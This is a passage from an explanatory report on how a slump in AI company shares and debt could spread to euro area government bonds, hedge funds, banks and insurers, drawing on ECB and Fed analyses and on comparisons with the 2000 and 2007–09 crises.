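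Funds can also make departing investors pay the cost of their exit. Under swing pricing, a fund lowers the price of its units on days of heavy redemptions. In the earlier example of 1,000 units, the fund would pay €95 instead of €100 for each of the 200 units redeemed. It would need only €19,000, which it could raise by selling bonds with a quoted value of €20,000. The other 800 units would still share €80,000 of bonds, so each would still be worth €100, and nobody would gain by leaving first.

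Swing pricing works only if the manager estimates the discount correctly, which is hardest in a panic. If the true discount were 10 per cent and the fund charged only 5, savers would still gain by leaving early. The fund would also still have to sell the bonds, so the method protects its remaining savers more than it protects the bond market.

A fund can stop the sales by limiting or suspending withdrawals. Several Swedish corporate bond funds suspended withdrawals for a few days in March 2020, when their managers could not establish reliable prices. The suspensions gave the managers time, but savers who needed their money for a bill could not get it. Savers at other funds may also rush to withdraw before their own fund closes. Withdrawal limits are therefore most useful when savers know about them in advance and expect them to apply equally to everyone.

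Other investors may buy what the funds sell. An insurer or pension fund that will not need its money for ten years can buy a sound company's bond at a discount and hold it. If a forced sale lowers the price of a bond with a duration of five years by 2 per cent, its yield rises by about 0.4 percentage points. That extra yield is attractive to a long-term investor who still expects the company to repay, because it comes with little extra risk.

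March 2020 offers only limited support for the idea that investors who do not usually have to sell would steady the market by buying cheap bonds. They did not buy enough then to stop spreads from quadrupling, and many waited until central banks had promised to step in. In an AI slump, they would also have losses of their own on AI shares. They would probably still buy many of the cheap bonds over several months, but a fund that has to pay its savers within days cannot wait that long.

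## How government bond markets could be drawn in

The AI boom and a later slump could each raise governments' borrowing costs. During the boom, AI firms and governments seek money from the same investors, so governments may have to pay more to borrow. If AI shares then fall, investors who have lost money or need cash might sell the government bonds they already own. But the slump would also reduce AI firms' competition for investors' money.

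### Competition for lenders while the boom lasts

In a simplified example, investors have €100 billion a year for new long-dated bonds with high ratings. Governments sell €90 billion of these bonds and companies sell €10 billion. If hyperscalers then want to borrow another €10 billion, yields have to rise until investors find more money or other borrowers drop out. If each rise of 0.1 percentage points drew in another €5 billion, from bank deposits or from abroad, yields would have to rise by 0.2 percentage points. If higher yields drew in no new money, the hyperscalers could borrow only if others borrowed less. Governments rarely drop out, because they have to pay pensions and salaries whatever the yield, so crowding out would mainly raise their interest bills.

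ECB staff have looked for signs of this in the euro bond market. *Big tech, big debt*, an ECB blog post of 31 August by Anne Duquerroy and three colleagues, tracks investor demand and credit spreads through three announcements of large euro bond sales by Amazon and Alphabet. The post measures demand by the cover ratio, which is investors' orders for a new bond divided by the amount on sale.

Cover ratios for hyperscalers' bonds began to fall mid-year, while those for euro area companies stayed strong. Spreads showed the same contrast. Duquerroy and colleagues thought the weaker demand was probably a return to normal, because investors now expected a steady flow of long-dated bonds and wanted higher returns for holding them.

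The post, which covers government bonds only briefly, reports no spillover to them in the euro area so far. It attributes this to the smaller amounts that hyperscalers borrow there and to resilient government bond markets. In the United States, it notes, AI firms' demand for long-term money has reportedly contributed to a recent rise in long-term real yields (yields after inflation). Lagarde cited the post in her November letter to the two members of parliament, writing that ECB analysis pointed to "no significant impact on government bond yields". She added that euro area investors had recently increased their holdings of government bonds, even as they absorbed the hyperscalers' debt.

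This is fairly weak evidence for a claim about government bonds. The post's charts cover only corporate bonds, and it has no estimate of what government yields would have been without the hyperscalers' sales. Inflation, central bank decisions and budget news move those yields every day, so an effect of a few basis points could easily go unnoticed. The figures also stop on 20 August, before French yields surged in the autumn and Alphabet and Meta sold euro bonds in November.

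Lagarde's conclusion is still plausible because the hyperscalers' euro bonds, at about €54 billion after the November sales, equal only roughly 0.4 per cent of the more than €13 trillion that euro area governments owe.

Hyperscaler debt competes more closely with government debt in very long bonds, which insurers and pension funds buy to match payments they owe decades from now. An insurer that owes pensions in 25 years can cover them with French government bonds or with Alphabet's. Hyperscalers accounted for 15 per cent of the increase in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026. Duquerroy and colleagues found strong demand from insurers and pension funds, and suggested that these investors may see hyperscaler debt as an alternative to some safe-haven securities.

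They also described three ways in which more borrowing by big technology firms could raise borrowing costs for others. Investors who expect many new bonds may wait for higher yields before buying. Investors with limits on how much they can hold may sell other bonds to make room. Index funds have to shift money from other bonds to those of a borrower whose weight in the index grows, though this would affect governments mainly where one index covers both corporate and government bonds.

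The ECB said in the Review that bond sales by American technology firms might in future crowd out governments and other companies, but that there was no clear sign of this yet, according to *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Lagarde also said it was uncertain how future AI borrowing would affect yields.

### Why a slump would ease the competition

If AI revenue disappointed, hyperscalers would probably cancel data centres they had not started and sell fewer bonds. In the example above, the extra €10 billion of borrowing would disappear and yields could fall back by 0.2 points. Investors who had been buying Alphabet's bonds would need an alternative, and long government bonds are the obvious choice.

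The relief might take time, because a firm whose revenue has fallen short may have to borrow more at first to meet its off-balance-sheet commitments. But it should follow eventually, and the danger to governments in a slump would come from forced sales.

### How hedge funds borrow against government bonds

Funds that face redemptions may sell government bonds because those are the easiest assets to sell. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for professional and wealthy investors, might sell even if no investors withdraw money, because they borrow so much. Many borrow through repo, a short-term loan secured by a bond that the borrower sells and agrees to buy back.

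A hedge fund that wants a government bond worth 100 can hand it to a lender and receive 98 in cash. The missing 2 is the haircut, the part of the bond's value that must be the fund's own money. The largest holding a fund can finance in this way is:

bonds held = capital ÷ haircut

With a haircut of 2 per cent, a fund with capital of 2 can hold 100 of bonds. If the lender becomes nervous and asks for 4 per cent, the same capital supports only 50. The fund has to sell half its bonds, although their price has not changed and the government that issued them is no less able to pay.

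A small loss makes this worse. If the bonds fall by 0.5 per cent, the fund has bonds worth 99.5 and capital of 1.5. It can then keep 75 of the bonds and has to sell 24.5 if the haircut is 2 per cent, or keep 37.5 and sell 62 if the haircut is 4 per cent.

Repo loans often last only a day or a few weeks, so lenders can change their terms quickly. In the ECB article *Central clearing and the growing presence of non-bank financial intermediation*, O'Donnell and Tamburrini found that non-banks' rapid growth in euro area government bond repo was concentrated in trades without a clearing house. In those trades, the lender and the borrower agree on the haircut between themselves.

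Funds with this much debt are more likely to be doing the basis trade than simply betting that bond prices will rise. In the basis trade, a fund buys a government bond and sells a futures contract, which is a promise to deliver such a bond later at a price fixed today. If the bond costs 100 and the gap between the two prices exceeds the cost of the loan by 0.1, the fund earns 0.1 with little risk from ordinary price changes. That is a poor return on 100, but if the fund put in only 4 of its own capital, it earns a good return of 2.5 per cent in perhaps three months. Funds in this trade hold positions worth about 25 times their capital, according to the ECB's May 2026 Review as reported in Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat to European bond market*.

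As with currency contracts, a fund can face a margin call even when it has lost nothing overall. If bond prices rise by 2 per cent, a fund with capital of 4 has to pay out half of that on the futures contract before it can borrow more against the bond. If it can't raise the cash, it closes the trade by selling the bond and buying back the futures contract.

An AI slump could spread to these positions through hedge funds that also own AI shares. For example, a fund might have capital of 10, with 6 supporting shares and 4 supporting 100 of government bonds. If it lost 1 on the shares, its manager might cut every position by a tenth to keep risk in line with the remaining capital, and so sell 10 of government bonds. Banks might also raise haircuts for all the hedge funds they lend to once markets became volatile, including funds that had never bought AI shares. The amount of selling would depend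 on how much the big holders of government bonds and the big holders of AI shares overlap.

### What hedge funds have done in European bond markets

Hedge funds accounted for 56 per cent of trading in euro area government bonds in 2023, up from 26 per cent in 2018. Finadium's *ECB blog*, which summarises Ferrara, Linzert and colleagues' ECB post *Hedge funds* (2024), reports these figures from the trading platform Tradeweb. They measure trading rather than ownership, so a hedge fund that buys and sells the same bond every week adds far more to the total than a pension fund that keeps it for ten years.

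Schmidt's *The footprint of hedge funds in euro area sovereign bond markets* (2026), a study in the November Review, examines how hedge funds operate in these markets through repo. The ECB is concerned that funds could close their positions so quickly that yields rise sharply without any major change in the economy, according to Hedgeweek's report on the Review, *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility*. Vujčić pointed out that five large firms do a substantial share of the trading. If they hold similar positions, a loss that makes one sell would probably hit the others on the same day.

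The ECB also credits hedge funds with buying new government debt and making bonds easier to trade. Hedgeweek's *Governments lean on hedge funds to absorb rising bond issuance* describes them buying large volumes of new debt. Without them, governments might already be paying higher yields, but the funds' presence is a risk in bad times.

Investors sold French government bonds heavily in October 2026, which partly tested this mechanism. Hedgeweek's *European bond market turmoil places hedge funds under scrutiny* describes the attention that hedge funds then attracted, but its *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off* reports that France's short-term funding markets stayed largely stable. That makes it unlikely that many lenders raised haircuts and funds sold in response. Vujčić likewise said that hedge funds had made earlier rises in spreads worse but that the markets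 had settled afterwards.

Hedge funds also seem willing to pay more for repo when they have to. In the market for German government bonds, a 10 per cent rise in repo costs reduces their borrowing by only 1 per cent, according to research described in *Elastic cash inelastic repo* (Knab, 2026). A modest rise in repo costs would therefore be unlikely to make them dump German bonds. A higher haircut could, because it limits how much a fund can borrow at any price.

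Forced selling disrupted the British government bond market in 2022. British pension funds had used repo and derivatives to gain exposure to more government bonds than they could buy with their own money. When the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, 30-year yields rose by more than a percentage point within days. The funds had to find collateral and sold bonds to raise the cash, which pushed yields higher until the Bank of England stepped in. But that shock began in government bonds, so the funds lost money on the assets they had borrowed against. A fall in AI shares would have to be very large, or cause the same investors heavy losses, to have a similar effect.

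### The strain on governments before any AI slump

Governments would enter such a slump with large debts and high bond yields. The ECB warned in its press release on the November Review that high public debt and growing funding needs had increased the risk of sudden falls in bond prices, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Higher energy prices and weak growth could strain budgets further and leave governments less room to respond to a shock. Long-term yields are already at their highest in two decades and are projected to rise further in the coming years, according to Xinhua's English report on the Review.

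The mix of investors who buy government bonds has also changed. The ECB warned in its November 2025 Review that a sudden fall in government bond prices would be harder to absorb because investors had become more sensitive to price. A central bank that buys bonds to support the economy, as the ECB used to, does not sell them just because their price has fallen. But if a hedge fund has capital of 4 for every 100 of bonds, a 2 per cent fall in their price wipes out half its capital, and it might have to sell.

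Japanese investors may also withdraw. Japan's insurers, banks and pension funds bought large amounts of foreign government debt, including French bonds, during the decades when Japanese bonds paid almost nothing. Suppose an insurer in Tokyo earns 5 per cent a year on a French bond and pays 2 per cent to protect itself against a fall in the euro, leaving it with 3 per cent. If a Japanese bond comes to pay 3 per cent as well, lending to France brings extra risk but no extra income. The insurer could then make borrowing harder for France without selling anything, by letting its French bonds mature and investing the money at home. Although unrelated to AI, such a withdrawal would leave fewer buyers for any bonds that hedge funds had to sell.

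France is the clearest case of strain in the euro area. Its ten-year yield rose from 4.47 per cent on 21 September to above 5 per cent a month later (Euronews, *French government 10-year bond yield tops 5% for first time since 2002*, 2026). A rise of that size cuts the price of a ten-year bond by about 4 per cent. Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) attributed the pressure to doubts about whether France could repair its public finances and to street protests.

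Investors judge the risk in French bonds mainly by how much more they yield than German bonds of the same maturity. ING put this spread at 174 basis points in late October, after it touched 178 the day before, according to EconoTimes' *ING Says Euro Could React to French Risk Near a 200-Basis-Point Spread* (2026). The spread had narrowed to 164 by 2 November, according to a Chinese market bulletin, 每日经济新闻's *法国、德国10年期国债收益率差开盘收窄1个基点至164个基点* (2026). ABC Bourse's *L'écart de taux se creuse entre la France et l'Allemagne* (2026) reports that it was widening again on 16 November.

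CFi.CN reported on 19 November that the spread between French and German government bond yields had risen to 175 basis points, its highest since 2011. That fits October better than mid-November, because the spread had already reached 178 basis points in October, and Hedgeweek wrote on 19 November that it had narrowed somewhat since. Either way, lenders want about 1.75 percentage points more from France than from Germany at times of stress.

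Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, a report for the news agency Dow Jones, says the ECB believes the French spreads reflect how investors see the risk. CFi.CN reports that the ECB considered bond markets to be working smoothly and the average euro area spread to be low compared with earlier periods of stress. However, an average can hide trouble in one country, and French politics may bring more trouble before the presidential election in April.

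### How higher yields reach a budget

Like a company with fixed-rate bonds, a government pays a higher yield only on the debt it replaces and on new borrowing. If its debt is 110 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's annual output, and it refinances one eighth of the debt each year, it must sell new bonds worth 13.75 per cent of GDP. An extra percentage point of yield on those bonds costs about 0.14 per cent of GDP in the first year.

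For an economy of €3 trillion, roughly the size of France's, that is about €4 billion. New borrowing to cover a deficit of 5 per cent of GDP would add another 0.05 per cent of GDP. After eight years, the government would have replaced all the original debt, and if yields had stayed one percentage point higher throughout, it would be paying an extra 1.1 per cent of GDP, or €33 billion, a year.

A government's budget therefore depends more on how long yields stay high than on how high they briefly go. If forced sales raised yields by one percentage point for four weeks, the government would refinance debt worth only about 1 per cent of GDP in that time, and the extra interest would be 0.01 per cent of GDP a year, or about €300 million. The government might even postpone some of its own bond sales. A short panic in the bond market would hurt banks, insurers and funds that own government bonds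 far sooner than it hurt taxpayers. It would become a serious fiscal problem if it left investors with lasting doubts about the government's ability to repay.

### Whether investors would buy government bonds instead

When shares have fallen in the past, many investors have moved their money into safe government bonds, which raised the bonds' prices and lowered their yields. Economists call this the flight to safety, and it is a good reason to expect the opposite of what the ECB fears.

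The dotcom crash is an obvious comparison because it also began with technology shares. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Over roughly the same period, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from above 6 per cent to below 4 per cent. Investors who owned both therefore lost heavily on their shares but gained on their bonds.

More recent episodes also offer some support. Finadium's *ECB*, a summary of the ECB's November 2025 Review, reports that euro area governments benefited from a flight to safety after the United States announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. Slides for the ECB's May 2026 Review describe another flight to safety after war broke out in the Middle East, although some investors chose inflation-protected debt over ordinary bonds.

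Ordinary government bonds protect investors against a recession much better than against inflation. When inflation surged in 2022, shares and bonds fell together. An AI slump would reduce spending and so help to slow today's inflation, but if energy costs kept pushing prices up, government bonds would gain less than they did after 2000.

The protection also depends on which government the investor trusts. A Japanese saver who swaps French bonds for American ones takes on the risk of a different currency, while a saver in the euro area can swap French bonds for German ones without leaving the euro. Germany has much lower debt relative to its economy, and its bonds are the usual benchmark for the euro area. A flight to safety can therefore happen within the euro area, as investors sell some governments' bonds and buy others'.

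A simple sum shows when France would lose from this:

change in French yield = change in German yield + change in the French spread

In a hypothetical example, German bonds yield 3.3 per cent and French bonds 5 per cent before AI shares fall. Nervous investors then lower the German yield to 2.8 per cent. If the French spread over German bonds widens from 170 to 200 basis points, France pays 4.8 per cent, less than before. If it widens to 245, France pays 5.25 per cent. If both bonds have a duration of about eight years, the German bond's price rises 4 per cent in either case. The French bond's price rises 1.6 per cent with a spread of 200 basis points and falls 2 per cent with a spread of 245.

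Something like the harsher case happened on 22 October. dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Anleihen legen wieder zu* (2026) reported that German government bonds rose, with the main futures contract up 0.65 per cent by late afternoon, while French bonds remained under pressure. But the cause was French budgets and politics, so the day shows only that the two markets can diverge. French and German yields both fell the next day, according to EconoTimes, so French bonds could still gain along with German ones even with the spread near its highest in 15 years.

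### Lost growth and tax revenue

A fall in AI shares could also damage government budgets even without trouble in the bond market. Vujčić warned, according to Hedgeweek, that a substantial fall could reduce personal consumption in Europe by about one percentage point. In the euro area, that would be around €80 billion a year.

The estimate looks high if it depends only on households' losses on the largest technology shares. People usually cut their spending by a few cents for each euro they lose on shares. At five cents, the €158 billion loss in the earlier example would reduce spending by about €8 billion, a tenth of Vujčić's figure. For the effect to reach one percentage point, the fall in share prices would have to spread to many other shares or make people worry about their jobs.

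If household consumption fell by 1 per cent, euro area GDP would fall by up to 0.5 per cent, because consumption makes up about half of it. The fall would be smaller if some of the lost spending would have gone on imports. As a rule of thumb, a European government's budget worsens by about half of any loss in GDP, because it collects less tax and pays more unemployment benefit. A 0.5 per cent fall in GDP would therefore worsen the budget by about 0.25 per cent of GDP, nearly twice the first-year cost of a one-percentage-point rise in yields. It would also raise an existing debt of 110 per cent of GDP to about 110.6 per cent, before any new borrowing.

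Lower yields would offset little of this at first. If the flight to safety reduced the French yield by 0.2 points, as in the milder case, a government with debt at 110 per cent of GDP would save about 0.03 per cent of GDP in the first year. Its deficit would still grow, giving investors who already doubted its finances more reason to demand a wider spread when it next borrowed.

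## Whether the losses would build on one another

An investor who loses €10 on AI shares and €5 on French government bonds has lost €15, and the total would be the same if the two falls came years apart. But if the investor bought the shares with borrowed money, the loss on the shares may cause the loss on the bonds. The lender demands cash and the investor sells French bonds to raise it, which lowers the price for everyone who owns them.

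Suppose that each euro of loss causes a further loss of *k* euros, which has the same effect in turn. Then:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − *k*)

A first loss of €10 billion grows to €12.5 billion if *k* is 0.2 and to €33 billion if *k* is 0.7. If *k* is 1 or more, the losses keep growing until a new buyer steps in.

Borrowing can raise *k* quickly. A fund that wants to keep its leverage at 3 sells €2 of assets for every euro it loses, and one that wants to keep it at 8 sells €7. If each euro of sales lowers the value of the funds' remaining assets by 10 cents, *k* is 0.2 with leverage of 3 and 0.7 with leverage of 8. The formula overstates the effect of long chains of selling, because the funds own less after each sale.

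### What would make the three risks combine

Vujčić warned that the risks in AI, government debt and non-banks could strike together. One event could cause all three, even if losses in one did not spread to the others. A sharp rise in long-term interest rates, for example, would lower the prices of AI shares and government bonds and hurt funds that had borrowed to buy either. Rates are already rising, and the ECB thinks banks and non-banks could lose money on their government bonds as a result, according to Xinhua. The risks may be more likely to coincide this way than through an AI slump, because a slump alone would probably lead many investors to buy safe government bonds.

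Losses could spread from AI investments to government bonds only if the same investors owned both and had borrowed against them, and if their lenders asked for money back when prices fell.

The ECB has evidence that banks and non-banks have money in both AI financing and government bonds, according to The Brussels Times. But many of them could bear a loss on one without selling the other. An insurer with 2 per cent of its assets in Alphabet's bonds and 20 per cent in French government bonds, for example, would hardly need to sell the French bonds because Alphabet's had fallen.

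The Fed has better evidence on borrowing. According to 樊, its November *Financial Stability Report* found that hedge fund leverage was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it. The borrowed money supports positions in US government bonds, interest rate derivatives and shares. Some large funds could therefore spread losses from the share market to the bond market, though the Fed's finding does not show that the same funds hold both, or how many of the shares are in AI firms.

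EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026) reports that, on lenders, the ECB pointed to the market turmoil of March 2020 and the British government bond crisis of 2022, where concentrated positions and shared sources of cash made both crises worse. However, neither crisis began with technology shares.

### How banks could pass on losses they do not bear

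Euro area banks have lent little to AI firms. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers on 9 November, put AI-related lending at about €62 billion, or 1.2 per cent of banks' committed lending to companies. The estimate uses industry codes, so it may include loans to software firms that have little to do with AI. It leaves out loans to data centres that count as real estate and loans through special-purpose companies, which are common in data-centre finance.

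A narrower ECB count covers 165 important companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries. By June, euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to them, of which about €11 billion was still undrawn, according to EconoTimes. Companies that run short of cash tend to draw on their credit lines, so the banks' lending to AI firms could rise just as those firms got into trouble.

Banks have much more capital than they could plausibly lose on these loans. Their global exposure to private credit is €62.5 billion, or 2.5 per cent of their equity, according to FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says*. That implies total equity of about €2.5 trillion. If banks lost 40 per cent of both their AI lending and their private credit, the loss would be about €50 billion, or 2 per cent of equity. The loss would be smaller if some loans are counted in both figures,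 as they may be.

In mid-2025, the large banks that the ECB supervises directly had top-quality capital of about 16 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. They also held liquid assets worth about one and a half times the cash they would expect to flow out in a 30-day crisis. The ECB (2026) plans to keep capital requirements broadly stable for 2027.

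But Vujčić wrote in the ECB Review's foreword that trouble could reach banks through their "strong links with non-banks". These links are loans, funding and credit protection.

Much of the lending takes the form of repo and securities lending. Walker (2026), in *European banks’ SFT exposures jump 14% to record €881bn*, reports that these exposures rose by 14 per cent to a record €881 billion at 29 European banks, including British ones. The borrower's collateral protects the bank, which can also ask for a larger haircut or refuse to renew the loan when prices swing. Either step may force the borrower to sell assets, which would worsen the slump even if the bank itself lost nothing.

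Non-banks also fund banks, by depositing spare cash with them and buying their bonds. *Financial stability risks from linkages between banks and the non-bank financial intermediation* (2026), a report from the European Union's systemic risk watchdog, the ESRB, contrasts European banks with American banks, which lend more to non-banks than they borrow from them. The ECB warned in its November 2025 Review that links between banks and non-banks could expose weaknesses in bank funding when markets were under stress.

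For example, a fund facing a margin call might withdraw €50 million from its bank and send it to a clearing house. If the clearing house deposits the money at another bank, the banking system has lost nothing, but the fund's bank has to replace €50 million. Liquidity rules prepare banks for this by making them assume that financial firms would withdraw most of their short-term deposits within 30 days, but replacement funding can still cost more. The ECB wrote that the recent fall in government bond prices was already raising banks' funding costs, so part of the link between government debt and banks is visible even without an AI slump.

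### Credit protection from non-banks

Banks also depend on non-banks to cover some of their loan losses. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans on its books but pays investors to bear part of the losses. *Bank reliance on credit protection providers via synthetic risk transfers* (Storz, 2026), published in the November Review, examines this dependence.

Suppose a bank has €1 billion of loans and needs €100 million of capital to support them. Investors agree to cover the first €80 million of losses for five years in return for an annual fee, and hand over the €80 million at the start. The bank now needs perhaps €15 million of capital for those loans, so it can use the other €85 million to support new lending. If the investors have lost money on AI debt by the time the contract ends, they may refuse to renew it. The bank must then find up to €85 million of capital, depending on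 how many of the original loans are still outstanding, or reduce its lending.

Non-bank investors protect about €630 billion of euro area bank loans in this way (Jakubowski, 2026, *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market*). If every contract lapsed at once, banks would need about €54 billion of capital, assuming the same proportions as in the example. That is only about 2 per cent of their equity, and the contracts end at different times. A bank that relied heavily on these deals would be under more strain than the average bank.

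The protection that banks have already bought from investors should survive an AI slump if the investors have handed over the cash. An investor who has only promised to pay when losses occur might fail before paying. And if investors borrowed the money they put in from another bank, some of the risk that the first bank sold has returned to the banking system.

*The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026), a BIS paper, describes the risks as modest for now because the market is small relative to banks' balance sheets. More complex deals and greater reliance on non-banks could change that, and the risks could grow unnoticed because information is limited. Worldwide, these deals protected almost €800 billion of loans at the end of 2024, and annual issuance had grown fivefold since 2016, according to AIMA's *BIS calls for enhanced monitoring of SRT market despite ‘modest’ risks* (2026).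 The evidence for this link therefore supports concern about tighter bank lending after an AI slump more than concern about bank failures.

### When insurers and pension funds have to sell

Insurers have more at stake in private credit than banks do. Those in the euro area hold about €211 billion of it, according to Private Equity Wire's *ECB says no systemic private credit risk*. In May 2026 the ECB tested what a severe shock to private credit would do to different kinds of investor. As Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says* (2026) describes, the exercise had three stages:

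1. Investors lose money directly on private credit.
2. Loans to software firms in related debt markets also fall in value.
3. Other markets reprice, which adds second-round losses.

Insurers lost the most in absolute terms because they own shares, which fell in the wider repricing, and often rank behind other lenders for repayment. According to Newsquawk's *ECB Financial Stability Review*, the ECB concluded that private credit alone was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, but that insurers and pension funds could face larger losses if leveraged loans, high-yield bonds and shares also fell. The exercise was illustrative and began in private credit, but it is the closest thing the ECB has to a test of its present warning. It shows that an investor's direct exposure can be a poor guide to its total loss.

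Investors do not always sell after large losses. A pension fund that owes payments in 2050 can wait for prices to recover, and its members usually cannot withdraw their money early. An insurer can wait too if it has enough capital and its customers keep their policies.

Suppose an insurer owes its customers 100 and holds 90 in bonds and 20 in shares. Its capital is 10, and it must keep at least 5. If the shares fall 30 per cent, its capital drops to 4, and it may have to sell shares to reduce its risk.

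The insurer's capital then depends on interest rates, because the value of its promises, like the price of a bond, rises when yields fall. If the promises have a duration of ten years and the bonds one of eight, a fall of half a percentage point in yields adds 5 to what the insurer owes but only 3.6 to the value of its bonds, so its capital shrinks to 2.6. If yields rise by half a point instead, its capital recovers to 5.4. A flight to safety, which lowers yields and helps many other investors in a slump, would therefore make this insurer more likely to sell.

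European life insurers faced falling share prices and yields at the same time after the dotcom boom. In 2002 and early 2003 many sold shares in a weak market to protect their capital, and the British regulator relaxed its solvency tests to reduce the pressure to sell. Current European rules lower the capital that insurers must hold against shares when share prices have fallen sharply, partly to prevent such sales.

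Rising yields can also force insurers to sell assets, because customers may cash in old policies to earn more elsewhere. In February 2023 the Italian authorities froze withdrawals at the life insurer Eurovita. Losses on bonds had reduced its capital, and customers were leaving. Pension funds that use derivatives to protect against falling yields also have to meet margin calls when yields rise, as the British funds did in 2022. Long-term investors are therefore most likely to steady the market when they have spare capital, few derivatives and few customers leaving.

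### What the slumps of 2000 and 2007 suggest

The dotcom slump and the 2007–09 financial crisis show how little the size of the first loss reveals about the damage that follows.

| | Dotcom slump, 2000–02 | Financial crisis, 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| First loss | More than $8 trillion on US shares | About $565 billion on US home loans and related securities, by an IMF estimate of April 2008 |
| Main holders | Households, investment funds and pension funds | Banks, off-balance-sheet vehicles and insurers |
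| Borrowing | Investors' loans from brokers peaked at about $280 billion, less than 2 per cent of share values | Some investment banks had assets of up to 40 times their capital and borrowed much of the money overnight |
| What failed | Internet and telecoms firms such as WorldCom, but no large bank | Lehman Brothers failed, and governments rescued the insurer AIG and many banks |

The loss on shares was about fourteen times the estimated loss on home loans, yet the 2001 recession was short and mild, while US output fell by about 4 per cent in the later crisis. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, drew this contrast in a 2012 speech to argue that weaknesses in the financial system had made the mortgage losses so destructive. Households had also lost trillions of dollars on their homes, many of them bought with borrowed money, so lenders' losses were only part of the cause.

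In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, an American money market fund, had only 1.2 per cent of its assets in Lehman's debt. When Lehman failed, investors asked for about two-thirds of their money back within two days. Many then withdrew from similar funds, which had been an important source of short-term loans to companies and banks. In the repo market, haircuts (the discounts lenders apply to collateral) on some mortgage securities rose from almost nothing in early 2007 to more than 40 per cent in late 2008, so investors who had borrowed against those securities had to find cash or sell.

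AI shares look more like the dotcom case, because households and funds own many of them without having borrowed. A severe fall might also be smaller than the dotcom loss relative to the economy. Hepp's stress test for Chicago Booth assumed losses of $10 trillion to $14 trillion on AI-linked shares, or about a third to a little under half of annual US output. The dotcom loss was more than three-quarters of annual output, though that figure covers the whole share market.

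The investment boom is also smaller than the dotcom boom on one measure. In *The AI boom and its risks*, Weidensteiner and Balz (2026) expected real US investment in IT equipment and software this year to be about 50 per cent above its 2022 level, compared with a rise of 120 per cent at the same stage of the dotcom boom. The two economists, who work at the German bank Commerzbank, thought in July that the AI boom would probably continue for now. According to 樊, the Fed compared data centres with the telecoms networks of the 1990s and found that the pace of investment might soon exceed that cycle. These findings are compatible because data centre investment can grow much faster than IT spending as a whole.

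Its debt makes the AI boom more like the situation in 2007. The Fed estimates that publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion by October. That is close to the roughly $1.3 trillion of subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) outstanding in 2007, although the US economy is now more than twice as large before adjusting for inflation. An AI slump would probably start like the one in 2000, but it could continue like the one in 2008, depending on how lenders, and those who lend to them, reacted.

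### Where the likeness to subprime holds

Puga and co-authors wrote in the ECB's study of AI debt that the rapid shift to borrowing recalls both earlier bubbles. Lichtenberg lists five similarities to subprime, drawn from their study.

The strongest parallel with the 2007–08 financial crisis is the use of obligations that do not appear on a balance sheet. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its investment vehicles onto its balance sheet, to stop the vehicles from selling them cheaply and losing their credit ratings. Hyperscalers may also have to recognise large obligations after their prospects have worsened. But Citigroup's vehicles depended on short-term loans, and when lenders withdrew, the bank had to act within months. A data centre's lenders have usually committed their money for years, and the tenant's lease moves onto its balance sheet on a schedule that investors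 can anticipate. A hyperscaler also gets computing capacity for its rent, while Citigroup got assets that few others wanted.

Circular financing resembles the telecoms boom more than the subprime mortgage boom. Around 2000 the equipment maker Lucent had promised customers about $8 billion of financing, and it suffered when many of them could not pay. The problem in the mortgage boom was that investors could not see how good the loans inside a security were. With AI deals, much of what investors cannot see is how strong demand is. An investor who misjudges demand will probably overpay for shares. The resulting loss would resemble those of the dotcom crash, unless the supplier or its customer had also borrowed against the expected sales.

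In their credit ratings, data-centre bonds resemble the mortgage securities of 2006 more closely than the hyperscalers' own debt does. Rating agencies gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities because they assumed that many homeowners would not default at the same time. The official American inquiry found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bonds on different data centres may also all depend on AI firms wanting the space and being able to pay for it. However, investors already demand a higher return from hyperscalers than the ratings imply, whereas in 2006 many bought mortgage securities because they trusted the ratings, and the shock came when they stopped trusting them.

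The fourth likeness, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, does not fit subprime very well. A house normally lasts longer than a mortgage, whereas an AI chip may lose most of its value before its owner repays the loan. Refinancing is a more useful comparison. Many subprime borrowers could afford the low payments of the first two years but needed a new loan before the payments rose, and when house prices fell, they could not get one. A chip owner whose collateral has lost value could also struggle to refinance. The main mismatch in 2007 was the opposite one, because investors had borrowed for days or weeks to hold mortgages that ran for decades. Long loans increase a lender's loss if an AI borrower defaults, but they make a sudden run much less likely.

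Leverage outside banks was central to the earlier crisis and is harder to judge now. Private credit funds generally borrow far less relative to their capital than Lehman did, and many can limit withdrawals. Some American private credit funds open to ordinary investors are already limiting them. The Fed found that these funds, known as business development companies, had fallen in price and that withdrawals exceeded new investment, according to 樊. Limits stop the funds from having to sell loans quickly, but a fund that is losing investors has less to lend when a data-centre owner needs to refinance. Hedge funds have much more leverage, but they use a good deal of it to hold government bonds. As far as the evidence shows, the AI risk and the highest leverage in 2026 are mostly in different institutions, whereas in 2007 the same firms held the bad loans and the excessive debt.

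The profits of the largest AI borrowers also set them apart from subprime homeowners. AI developers and specialist computing firms resemble those homeowners most closely, because they may need new money from investors to keep up their payments, much as many of the homeowners needed house prices to keep rising.

### What the Fed and the IMF add

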